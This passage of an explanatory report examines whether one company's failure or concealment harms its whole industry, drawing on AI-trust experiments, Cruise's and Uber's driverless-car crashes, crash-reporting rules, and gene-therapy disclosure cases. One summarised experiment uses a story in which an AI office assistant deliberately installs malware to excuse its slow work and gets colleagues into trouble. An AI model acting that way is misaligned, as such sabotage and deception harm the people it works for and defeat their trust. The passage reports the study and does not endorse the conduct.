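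Insurers can also spread the damage from one company's failure to others. Barnett and King quote a broker who said that after Bhopal, some insurers became reluctant to cover any business that handled chemicals, even when it posed no danger to the public. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators came to think that an accident at one plant could hurt them all. The founding chairman of their self-regulatory body said that each plant's operator was "a hostage of each other licensee".

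### Do people blame all AI for one system's failure?

Experiments with AI have measured opinions more than purchases. Work by Longoni and colleagues on algorithms in government supports the idea that people see AI systems as alike. They gave participants real news stories about wrongly decided benefit or fraud cases. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and others that a person had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or person working for a different state was to make a similar mistake. In the first study, the average was 5.32 for algorithms and 4.84 for people. The gap was about the same size in a representative sample of Americans and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

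The gap also appeared in what people said they would do. After reading about a mistake in disability benefits, participants were somewhat less willing to apply for such benefits if an algorithm would calculate them than if a person would. Their average reluctance was 3.15 out of 7 for the algorithm and 2.63 for the person.

The researchers made the gap disappear in two studies. In one, they told some participants that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that the algorithms had very little in common. This lowered the average expectation that another algorithm would fail from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. In the other, the gap disappeared when participants read that a person would make the final decision with an algorithm's help.

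An AI developer might therefore protect itself from a competitor's failure by explaining how its own system differs. That would be harder outside an experiment, because customers would have to believe a company with an obvious interest in claiming to be different. Even passing a government inspection brought the Chinese dairy companies no visible benefit. The explanation would also have to be true, and AI models built in similar ways may well share faults.

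All participants in these studies read about a failure, so the studies don't show how much the news raised their expectations of a second mistake.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) did include such a comparison in two experiments with American participants. In the first, 720 people read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In one version of the story, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind, which got colleagues into trouble. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated how likely chatbot or human assistants in general were to behave immorally.

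In the second experiment, 684 people received the same story about an assistant named Ezal and rated how likely AIs in general and humans in general were to behave immorally. The ratings below run from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more likely.

| Group rated | After ordinary conduct | After sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
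| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In one study, sabotage by a single AI assistant clearly worsened participants' opinion of AI as a whole, while sabotage by a single human barely affected their opinion of humanity. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. But participants had started with a better opinion of AIs, which left more room for it to drop, and even after the sabotage they thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave immorally.

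The comparison with all humans may also exaggerate how unusual AI is. People know many humans and are human themselves, so they learn little about humans in general from one stranger's bad behaviour. In the first experiment, where participants judged a single occupation, they also judged human assistants more harshly after a colleague's sabotage, and the difference between human assistants and chatbots was small enough to be due to chance. AI companies are more like members of an occupation than members of the human race. On this evidence, they may share a reputation much as companies in other industries do.

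Manoli and colleagues measured people's reactions immediately after they read an invented story in both experiments, and did not test whether the effect lasted. They also excluded about 18% of recruits, largely for misidentifying whether the assistant was a human or an AI, so the remaining participants may have been unusually attentive. The stories named no developer. A person who thinks worse of "AIs, in general" after reading about Ezal might still trust a particular company's model, or might switch to it from the model that failed.

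### Other developers after the Hugging Face breach

The experiments predate the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They can suggest how people might have reacted to it, but not whether other AI companies lost or gained business.

A share-price study like Barnett and King's would have had little data to use. Anthropic did not sell shares to the public until November, so it had no public share price in July to react to the breach. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had one, but it earns most of its money from other businesses. Anthropic's sale succeeded despite the incidents in its prospectus, but that doesn't show what investors would have paid if the incidents hadn't happened.

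Weekly figures for customers' spending at each developer would be more informative. A shift in spending from the breached company to its competitors would suggest that customers saw the problem as that company's own, while a fall at every developer would suggest that they blamed the technology. However, a loss of a few per cent in one month could easily go unnoticed, because AI companies' sales have been growing quickly and customers also switch when a better or cheaper model comes out.

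Opinion polls could separate the two reactions more directly if they covered named companies as well as AI in general. A poll that covered only trust in AI would miss customers who had lost faith in one developer and switched to another. Pollsters would also need a similar survey from before July for comparison, because many people were already worried about AI.

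## What did driverless-car companies withhold, and what followed?

Cruise, a San Francisco driverless-taxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), gave regulators and reporters an incomplete account of a crash in October 2023. Three weeks later it lost permission to run cars without drivers in California. Cruise (2024) published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which had collected more than 205,000 internal documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors. The report quotes what employees wrote to one another as they decided what to disclose, so it offers some evidence of whether they were protecting their company or their industry.

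### The crash in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco, threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

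The first news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's leaders spent much of the night trying to correct them. At 12:16 a.m., staff drafted a line for reporters saying the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman, which they believed at the time. At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, wrote in a channel with 77 employees that the car seemed to have moved again with her underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where staff discussed the dragging, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. By then Cruise had a 45-second video that showed the dragging.

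Cruise's leaders decided not to correct what they had told the press. Staff kept giving reporters the false account into the afternoon, along with a video that ended at the moment of impact. The head of communications wanted to avoid another round of news coverage and argued that the company had no obligation to share anything with the press.

With officials, Cruise planned to play the full video and wait for questions. The results varied.

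| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them on 3 October | How they learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A false statement and a shortened video | A *Forbes* article on 6 October |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator | A briefing in which the video failed | The full video, which Cruise sent that afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A briefing with a video whose content is in dispute | Another government agency |
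| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The full video | The video itself, at the meeting |
| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that left out the dragging | The full video, which Cruise supplied on 19 October |

Before the NHTSA briefing, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case NHTSA asked about it. During the video, Wood's internet connection failed. NHTSA's staff didn't see the movement or ask about it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it.

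Most of the Cruise employees at the DMV briefing remembered playing the full video, but the DMV's officials and one Cruise employee remembered it differently. A search of Wood's computer could not establish which account was right. Colleagues later recalled hearing that someone at the briefing was relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. The city officials, who saw the video without interruption, noticed the movement immediately and asked to see it again.

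Cruise also had to give NHTSA a written account of the crash and what happened afterwards. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and two of the lawyers who reviewed it had attended the NHTSA briefing. Neither that report nor the ten-day update mentioned the dragging. Quinn Emanuel dates the update to 10 October, while NHTSA's *Consent Order* dates it to 11 October. Cruise first described the dragging to NHTSA in writing in a recall report on 2 November. It added the dragging to its crash report the next day, after GM pressed it to.

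### Why Cruise left out the dragging

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and the belief that showing the video would make an explanation unnecessary. Cruise had given the full video to NHTSA and shown it to city officials within a day of the crash, which suggests it was not trying to hide the footage from the DMV.

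But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. The software engineer Dan Luu thought Cruise's behaviour was normal for a technology company, and probably more open than most. If so, ordinary habits of handling the press and answering only the questions asked could explain much of what happened, without any plan to deceive.

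The criminal case makes the innocent explanation for the written reports harder to accept. In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years while Cruise met conditions such as setting up a safety compliance programme.

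Cruise was also unlikely to keep the dragging secret for long. The morning after the crash, an engineer warned colleagues that people could tell the car had moved by comparing video from before the impact with a bystander's video of where it stopped. City officials knew by that afternoon. A company weighing its losses carefully would therefore have disclosed the dragging, but Cruise's leaders seem to have been thinking mainly about the next day's headlines.

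### What it cost Cruise

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing both the car's behaviour after the collision and Cruise's failure to disclose that behaviour. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide within days, recalled 950 vehicles, and cut 24% of its workforce in December. Because the DMV cited both reasons, an honest briefing might not have prevented the suspension, and it is unclear how much of the damage came from the crash and how much from the omission.

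Cruise's three penalties came to $2,112,500, about a quarter of the $8 million that SFist (2024) says it paid the injured woman. On 20 June 2024 (CPUC, 2024), the utilities commission imposed its maximum fine of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise paid another $1.5 million under the consent order that NHTSA signed on 26 September and announced on 30 September. The criminal case added $500,000 on 14 November (Shepardson, 2024, *GM self-driving unit Cruise admits to submitting false report*).

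On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to build the business. The loss of public trust had probably made the business slower and more expensive to build, but GM did not name the crash as a reason and might have left the market even without the crash.

### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

Five years earlier, on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car had killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber could not have hidden the death, but outsiders didn't know how its testing had been going.

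The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the car-safety regulator, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and was not designed to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The human operator, who was supposed to watch the road, had been looking at a phone. The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona's oversight.

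Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, emailed executives to warn that the test cars were often in accidents and that some operators seemed poorly trained. He wrote that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February. The email became public only in December 2018, when *The Information* published it. The safety board counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit Uber's car, so the total alone doesn't prove that the cars were dangerous.

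The warning stayed inside Uber, and no federal rule then required the company to report minor test-car crashes as they happened. Cruise was required to report, but it left the most important fact out of its report.

### The federal rule on crash reports

NHTSA introduced that duty in June 2021 with its Standing General Order. The order applies to companies that NHTSA names, of which there were 106 in May 2026. They make or operate automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, or "Level 2" systems, which steer and brake but need an attentive human driver. A company must report certain crashes on public roads if the system was on during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

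NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) loosened several of the requirements from 16 June 2025.

| Requirement | Version in force from April 2023 | Version in force from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the most serious crashes | One day, with an update on the tenth day | Five days, with later updates only if important facts change |
| Minor damage to or by a fully automated car | Reportable | If under $1,000, reportable only if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved |
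| Level 2 crash in which a vehicle needs towing | Reportable | Reportable only if it also meets another test, such as an airbag deploying |
| Month with no crashes | Report required | No report |

Under both versions, companies must report crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. According to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, they no longer have to report, for example, a crash in which another vehicle hits a driverless car and causes less than $1,000 of damage, with no other serious consequences. NHTSA expects reports of such crashes to be less useful for finding defects. A company can face a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

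The changes probably wouldn't have excused Cruise. Its first report was on time but didn't describe the crash accurately. A longer deadline might help a company get the facts right, but more than 100 people at Cruise already knew them.

In a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, NHTSA kept the 2025 version of its crash-reporting order and said it planned to make the order a permanent regulation. It declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies, which leaves out some important failures. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that cars run by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, had illegally passed its stopped school buses 19 times. The cars had hit nobody, so the order did not require a crash report. Waymo recalled its software that December.

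The agency also declined to collect the total distance each company's cars travel, so its data cannot show how often they crash per mile. Waymo publishes its mileage. In 2025, its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes that caused suspected serious or fatal injuries. Waymo chose the comparison, but outsiders can check it more easily than an ordinary company claim because it relies on crashes that Waymo must report to NHTSA.

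### Crash descriptions as business secrets

A company that reports a crash can ask NHTSA to keep part of the report from the public. The order allows this for three items: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The company marks the words it considers confidential and submits a justification. NHTSA may reject the claim, but its public files omit whatever a company claims is confidential.

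Cruise failed to mention the dragging in its written account. Under this rule, a company could describe such an event fully to NHTSA and still ask it to withhold the description from everyone else. The regulator could investigate, but rivals would find it harder to learn from the failure, and customers might see only that a crash had injured a pedestrian.

Tesla has used the exception extensively. Federal data released during 2025 has a redaction notice in place of Tesla's accounts of crashes, including those involving the robotaxi service it had started in Austin that June. Waymo generally left its accounts public. When *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for more crash data, Tesla argued that competitors could use the information to judge how well each version of its technology worked. Tesla was citing its own commercial interest, perhaps sincerely, but Waymo faces the same competitors and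 publishes much more.

In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had reported many crashes months after they happened. The company blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

Consumer Reports, an insurers' safety institute and the transport departments of Texas and Virginia were among those who commented on the secrecy or reliability of the public reports in 2026. NHTSA replied that the law limited what it could release and that it would keep reviewing companies' claims. It rejected proposals for independent checks of each report, partly because the checks would delay warnings about defects.

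### Did the companies protect one another?

Cruise's messages on the night of the crash are almost entirely about Cruise. Its executives wrote that they were "under siege" and "drowning" in bad coverage. They also had a business reason to worry, because the DMV's director was due to visit that day to discuss expanding the fleet. In the messages Quinn Emanuel quotes, no one cites harm to other driverless-car companies as a reason for leaving out the dragging.

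Cruise later appealed to the industry's interests when it was trying to hold off regulators. In talking points for a call with NHTSA on 13 October, it objected that a formal investigation would be "reputationally harmful, particularly in a nascent industry". On 24 October its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, tried to talk the DMV's director out of the suspension and asked, "Is this what we want to do for the industry?" These remarks show that Cruise saw the industry's standing as a useful argument, but they are weak evidence that it had kept quiet three weeks earlier out of concern for the industry.

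In the 2026 consultation on crash reports, the main carmakers' trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked for five business days instead of five calendar days and questioned NHTSA's estimates of the work involved. According to NHTSA's summary, the objections to the order concerned definitions, scope and workload. The Alliance's requests are not enough to infer that it feared for the industry's reputation, though a trade body with that fear might make the same ones.

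After the death in Tempe, some companies quickly set themselves apart from Uber. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said within days that Waymo's technology would have been able to handle the situation. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, ran its software on the police video and announced that the software had detected Herzberg about a second before the impact. Both companies used a rival's failure to promote their own products, as one would expect if they hoped to limit the spillover or win business.

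Uber's crash also hurt other companies. Toyota and the chipmaker Nvidia suspended tests on public roads, and Boston asked two companies unconnected to Uber to stop testing there. In surveys by the motoring association AAA, the share of American drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. A fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system had also made the news that March, so Uber's crash may not account for the whole increase.

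The same surveys show no such jump after Cruise's crash. The share who were afraid was 68% in early 2023 and 66% in early 2024. The surveys therefore provide no evidence that Cruise's conduct turned the country further against driverless cars, though national figures could miss a change in San Francisco, where people were much more likely to encounter one.

Waymo seems to have ended up better off. California let Waymo keep operating when the state suspended Cruise, and in March 2024 the utilities commission approved Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles and the area south of San Francisco. Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 150,000 in October. Transport Topics noted in *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* that Waymo was moving into more cities when GM gave up on robotaxis. Waymo might have grown even faster if Cruise had never damaged public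 trust, or more slowly if Cruise had remained a strong competitor. In June 2024, Claims Journal reported that Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox were both under heavy scrutiny, but attributed this to crashes involving the companies' own vehicles.

Customers and regulators could tell Waymo from Cruise fairly easily. The two had separate cars, permits and safety records, and the DMV's complaint was about Cruise's software and candour. Companies' willingness to disclose failures would have faced a harder test if the fault had been in a component that both used, or if Waymo had known about the dragging before the public did. Quinn Emanuel's report contains no sign that any rival knew.

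## What went unreported in gene therapy, and what changed after a trial death?

Cruise's omissions involved one company, but in gene therapy, researchers at many universities and companies failed to report deaths and illnesses to the same public agency. Few people noticed until Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in September 1999.

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material, such as a working copy of a faulty gene, into a patient's cells. Most early trials carried the gene in a vector, usually a disabled virus that could enter cells but not multiply. The immune system may still react to the virus's outer shell. A large dose contains trillions of virus particles, and the immune reaction can be strong enough to destroy the patient's organs.

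### The trial in Pennsylvania

Gelsinger had a mild form of an inherited disorder that stops the liver from clearing ammonia, and diet and medicines largely controlled it. The University of Pennsylvania (Penn) trial he joined tested only the safety of a treatment and offered him no benefit. Steinbrook recounts in *The Gelsinger Case* that on 13 September doctors infused about 38 trillion particles of a modified adenovirus, a type of virus that can cause colds, into the artery supplying his liver. He was jaundiced and confused within a day, and died on 17 September after several organs failed.

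Another volunteer had received the same dose relative to body weight and recovered. *Cytokine Responses to Adenovirus and Adenovirus Vectors* describes a later experiment in which blood taken from Gelsinger before the treatment made immune cells react unusually strongly to the vector. This partly supports Penn's position that nobody could have foreseen his death, but the trial had already produced signs of liver damage.

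Patterson (2000), in *Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D*, testified for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, that the Penn researchers told the agency about the death immediately and said they thought the treatment was responsible. They had been much less open about earlier patients.

The trial's rules required the team to stop if any patient had a "Grade III" reaction, which for the liver meant enzyme levels at least five times normal. The FDA (2002), the federal regulator of drug trials, wrote to James Wilson, the scientist who sponsored the trial, that one patient's level of one enzyme had reached 7.9 times the normal limit in June 1998. In August 1998, Wilson told Penn's ethics board that there had been no significant toxicity related to the treatment. A year later, a month before Gelsinger's infusion, he wrote to the board that no serious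 adverse effects had occurred.

*How We Uncovered the Hidden Fatality in a Clinical Trial*, by *Washington Post* reporters Nelson and Weiss (2000), says that four volunteers in a row had such reactions. Penn failed to halt the trial and notify the FDA after the third and the fourth. Wilson had told the reporters that no earlier volunteer had suffered a serious side effect. When Nelson read him the draft article, Wilson suggested changing "serious" to "life-threatening".

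Volunteers also knew less than they should have. An early version of the consent form said that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar virus, but the version Gelsinger received left this out. The form did warn that liver inflammation could be life-threatening. Steinbrook points out that the monkeys that became gravely ill had received about 15 times Gelsinger's dose, adjusted for body weight, while monkeys given his dose had only minor liver damage. The omission therefore doesn't show that the team expected a death, but it meant Gelsinger couldn't weigh the evidence himself. His father, Paul, said at the hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Gene therapy* (2000) that Jesse believed the worst outcome would be a week of flu-like symptoms.

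Wilson had a financial interest in the vector. He had helped found Genovo, a company with rights to market his discoveries, and he and his family held 30% of it. Penn held 3.2%. By 1999 Genovo was paying more than $4 million a year to the institute Wilson directed at Penn. The consent form mentioned these interests in one sentence, without amounts. When a Penn committee reviewed the arrangement in 1995, the draft minutes included a question about how Wilson and the university could avoid liability if a patient died, but the final minutes omitted it.

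The documents show that Wilson and Penn stood to gain from a successful trial and that Wilson gave the ethics board false reassurance, but they don't show that he did so because of the potential gain. Wilson said that money had played no part in any clinical decision. A researcher who had spent years on a treatment might also play down bad results because he believed in it, not because he owned shares.

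### The missing reports

After Gelsinger's death, NIH asked every registered researcher using an adenovirus vector for safety data. The replies brought the known total to 691 serious adverse events. NIH's rules required researchers to report these events, but they had previously reported only 39 (5.6%), leaving 652 unreported. Senator Bill Frist, who chaired the U.S. Senate hearing in February 2000, cited the figure of 652 and called it "inexcusable". The Cancer Letter's *Republican Contenders Slam FDA Decision In Care Of Boy* (2000) reverses the numbers in its account of the hearing, making it seem that only 39 events had gone unreported.

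NIH soon raised its count of events in adenovirus trials to 970 and found about 100 more in other gene therapy trials, according to California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS*. The figure of 39 comes from the first count, so the proportion of all 970 reported on time may have been different.

The 652 events counted as serious adverse events, a category that covers any death, life-threatening event, hospital stay or lasting disability during a trial, whatever the cause. Many of the patients had advanced cancer or heart disease, and Patterson testified that most of the events came from the patients' illnesses, from other drugs such as chemotherapy, or from known effects of the vectors, such as fever. But a doctor who sees one death in a small trial may blame the disease and miss a pattern that might be visible across 93 trials. NIH could not look for such patterns without the reports.

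The regulator sometimes knew about deaths that the public didn't. The New York Times (1999) reported that two competing heart researchers, Ronald Crystal and Jeffrey Isner, had told the FDA but not NIH about six deaths in their trials. NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), the report of a working group set up after Gelsinger's death, explains how the two agencies' rules differed.

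| | FDA | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Trials covered | All | Those with NIH money, or at institutions receiving it for this kind of research |
| Who reports | The trial's sponsor, often a company | The researcher in charge |
| Events needing a prompt report | Serious, unexpected and associated with the treatment | All serious events, whatever the cause |
| Deadline | Seven days if fatal or life-threatening, otherwise 15 | Immediately |
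| Publication | Usually only with the sponsor's permission | Reports open to the public |

A researcher might report only to the FDA either to satisfy the regulator while avoiding publicity or because they misunderstood the rules.

### The reasons researchers and companies gave

Crystal and Isner said that the six patients had died of their underlying illnesses, so the rules didn't require a report to NIH. Isner also called the failure to report an oversight. Other researchers told the *Washington Post* they thought the duty to report had ended when NIH lost its power to approve trials, according to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*. But NIH restated the duty in its letters to researchers starting trials. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters suggested to the Senate that researchers had stopped taking NIH's committee seriously once it could no longer block their work.

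Confusion probably explains many of the missing reports. Researchers handed over hundreds of them within months once NIH asked directly, and people determined to hide failures would have been less likely to do that. But Gelsinger's death had also made refusing riskier, since investigators were already examining the field.

Some people sent reports to NIH but asked it to keep them secret, which confusion can't explain. California Healthline describes a leading scientist who gave NIH a few details of a patient's death and asked it to keep them off the public record. The drug company Schering-Plough asked to keep some of its patient data confidential. Its spokesman said NIH would still receive everything and the only question was what the public would see.

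A few researchers admitted to a financial motive, telling the *Post* that publishing deaths and illnesses, even those unrelated to the new genes, could "shake investor confidence in a gene therapy company". This is direct evidence of a private incentive to conceal, and it concerned confidence in a company rather than in gene therapy as a whole.

The industry's trade body, the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), came closer to arguing from the industry's shared interest. When NIH proposed in December 2000 to make all reports of serious adverse events public, BIO replied that the plan was a "grave risk to the biotechnology industry". BIO's *Recombinant DNA Research* argued that raw safety data could contain trade secrets. Most gene therapy companies had nothing to sell yet and lived on investors' money, which they would lose if competitors could read their results. BIO wanted government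 employees to review the raw reports confidentially.

BIO argued openly for secrecy on behalf of a whole industry, but the harm it described was competitors learning valuable information, not patients or the public turning against gene therapy. Its comments show a shared interest in confidentiality. They don't show that anyone withheld any of the 652 events to protect the field's legitimacy, though some members may have feared losing public support without writing it down.

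BIO also had reason to separate its members from Penn. H. Stewart Parker, head of the gene therapy company Targeted Genetics, spoke for BIO at the Senate hearing. In *Testimony of H. Stewart Parker*, Parker said that violations like those reported at Penn "absolutely cannot be tolerated" and offered to send NIH the safety reports that companies were already sending to the FDA, provided there was an agreement to keep commercial information confidential. Six months later, Targeted Genetics agreed to buy Genovo in a deal that was to give Wilson shares then worth about $13.5 million. The share price later collapsed.

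### What the government changed

Gelsinger's death began to affect other companies within weeks. In October 1999, the FDA halted two Schering-Plough cancer trials that delivered high doses of adenovirus to the liver. A company spokesman then disclosed that three liver cancer patients treated the same way as Gelsinger had suffered serious side effects. This was spillover, but the FDA had a sound reason to halt the trials, since they shared the feature that seemed to have killed Gelsinger. An NIH review of more than 70 trials with over 1,200 patients concluded that work with adenovirus could continue with greater caution.

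In January 2000, the FDA stopped all seven of the Penn institute's trials. Gelsinger's family sued, and settled privately that November. The Justice Department settled its case in February 2005, as Penn Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005) reports. Penn paid $517,496, about an eighth of what Genovo had been giving the institute each year, and a children's hospital that had taken part paid $514,622. Wilson accepted limits on his research with patients for at least five years. Penn, the hospital and Wilson did not admit the government's allegations.

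Press coverage had already pushed the agencies to share more. From December 1999, the FDA sent NIH weekly notices of the adverse events it had heard about. But the FDA's confidentiality rules still covered that information, so NIH had to go back to the researcher before publishing it. Lurie (2000), writing for the advocacy group Public Citizen in *Letter in the Washington Post on Death of Jesse Gelsinger in Study*, argued that the quarrel over NIH's rules missed the real problem, the FDA's failure to disclose.

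In November 2001, NIH largely adopted the FDA's criteria and deadlines and stopped researchers from marking the reports confidential. The new rules were easier to follow, partly because they required prompt reports only for events that were unexpected and might be linked to the treatment. Many of the 652 events would not have met that test.

Three members of the NIH working group had argued that researchers should report every serious event at once, whatever the suspected cause, because so much about the treatments was still unknown. A majority preferred common rules for both agencies and wanted experts to interpret the data before publication. A list of hundreds of deaths, most from cancer, could badly mislead the public. But if researchers may leave out "unrelated" deaths, they have to judge whether a treatment that nobody yet fully understands contributed to them.

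In March 2004 the NIH and FDA opened a public database of gene therapy trials, which researchers could also use to report adverse events securely. Researchers still had to report separately to the NIH until 2019, when it dropped the requirement as duplicating the FDA's work. That ended the route Nelson had used to get the official report of Gelsinger's death.

### Leukaemia in a French trial

Doctors at the Necker hospital in Paris were treating boys born almost without an immune system, a condition that usually kills in early childhood. They removed bone marrow cells, used a retrovirus to add a working gene, and returned the cells. Most of the boys gained a working immune system. In August 2002, one of them developed a leukaemia-like illness. The doctors alerted regulators and colleagues abroad, and the case was public by early October. They reported a second case around the end of the year.

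Disclosure immediately set back other researchers. The FDA paused three similar American trials after the first case. In January 2003 it stopped 27 trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells, including trials for other diseases. According to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*, the FDA eased the ban that April, after its advisers met to discuss safeguards. Britain let a similar trial in London continue.

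Researchers also learned from the news what to look for. The virus had inserted the new gene beside *LMO2*, a gene that can drive leukaemia, and scientists later designed vectors less likely to switch on neighbouring genes. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* reports that five patients in this group of trials developed leukaemia and one of them died.

For most American trials, the halt that followed disclosure began to lift after about three months. The leukaemia would have frightened patients and investors whenever it came out, so openness does not account for all of the field's later difficulties. Hiding it would have been hard anyway, because the children were under close medical care and more of them were falling ill.

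The French doctors also had less incentive to hide the leukaemia than a company would have had. A hospital ran the trial, and no company's share price depended on it. Regulators could weigh the leukaemia against the benefits of a treatment that had saved most of the boys from a deadly disease, whereas Gelsinger had been fairly well and stood to gain nothing. The case shows that a young field can survive prompt disclosure of a terrible side effect, though a treatment with less to offer might not have recovered so quickly.

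### Sarepta's third death

The American company Sarepta Therapeutics sells Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In March and June 2025 it announced that two teenage patients had died of liver failure. On 16 July it told investors that it would cut about 500 jobs and add a stronger warning to the drug's label. It did not mention that a third patient, a 51-year-old man, had died in an early trial of another Sarepta treatment that used the same type of virus.

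The company had known of that death since June and had reported it to the FDA, but the public learned of it from news reports on 17 July. Doug Ingram, then Sarepta's chief executive, defended the omission by saying that the death belonged to a different programme and wasn't central to the announcement. He did not claim to be protecting gene therapy as a whole. Investors could reasonably infer that Sarepta also wanted to reassure them on a day of heavy job cuts, which would be a private incentive.

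Sarepta had made the reports the FDA required, much as Crystal and Isner had for the six deaths in their trials about 25 years earlier. The FDA generally can't publish such reports, and by 2025 NIH no longer collected them.

On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys and halted the company's trials for the third patient's disease. Sarepta refused to stop shipments, then agreed three days later. On 28 July the FDA let it resume shipments for patients who could still walk, and in November the agency limited the drug to those patients.

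| News in 2025 | How it came out | Fall in Sarepta's shares |
|---|---|---|
| First death, March | Sarepta announced it | About 27% |
| Second death, June | Sarepta announced it | About 42% |
| Third death, July | The press reported it | About 36% |

Investors did not clearly punish exposed concealment more than prompt disclosure. The comparison is rough, because the third fall also reflected the FDA's request, and by then investors already knew that the treatment could be fatal. But a manager looking at these figures would see little financial reward for candour. A single day's share price doesn't measure the damage to a company's relations with doctors, patients and regulators.

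The FDA's action was narrower than in 1999 or 2003. It halted Sarepta's trials, not every trial using a related virus. The Swiss company Roche paused some orders, but these were for Sarepta's drug Elevidys, which Roche sells outside the United States. Regenxbio, which was developing a competing Duchenne treatment with a different version of the virus, continued its main trial and finished enrolling patients that autumn.

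In January 2026, Regenxbio announced that a child had developed a brain tumour about four years after receiving one of its other gene therapies, and that the FDA had paused work on that treatment and a similar one, also from Regenxbio. When regulators can tell which treatments share a danger, a company has less reason to fear a competitor's disclosure, although investors may still treat the companies alike.

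*Small populations, big impact*, a recent review of gene therapies for rare diseases, argues that responses to press coverage of harm can be disproportionate and delay progress for patients with few other options. Eric Kast, who has cystic fibrosis, told the Senate in 2000 that a cure might come too late for him if research slowed too much, California Healthline reports. Concern for such patients is a more sympathetic reason for researchers to stay silent than protecting investors. But the same review says each adverse event taught lessons that made gene therapy stronger, and other researchers can learn those lessons only if they hear about the event.

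## What have commercial spaceflight companies kept from the public?

Gene therapy researchers had to report deaths and serious illnesses to a federal agency, though many did not. American companies that fly people to space face lighter rules because Congress wanted the industry to gain experience before regulators set standards. The companies have not shared all of that experience with the public. Virgin Galactic, which sells short trips to the edge of space, twice called a flight a success without mentioning a problem that a journalist later revealed.

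### Flying at your own risk

A law passed in 2004 relies on informed consent. A company must tell its passengers in writing about the risks of launch and re-entry, the safety record of its vehicle, and the vehicle's lack of government certification. Passengers and companies also waive legal claims against each other. The arrangement depends heavily on companies being open about a vehicle's past failures, because passengers who don't know about them can't properly weigh the risk.

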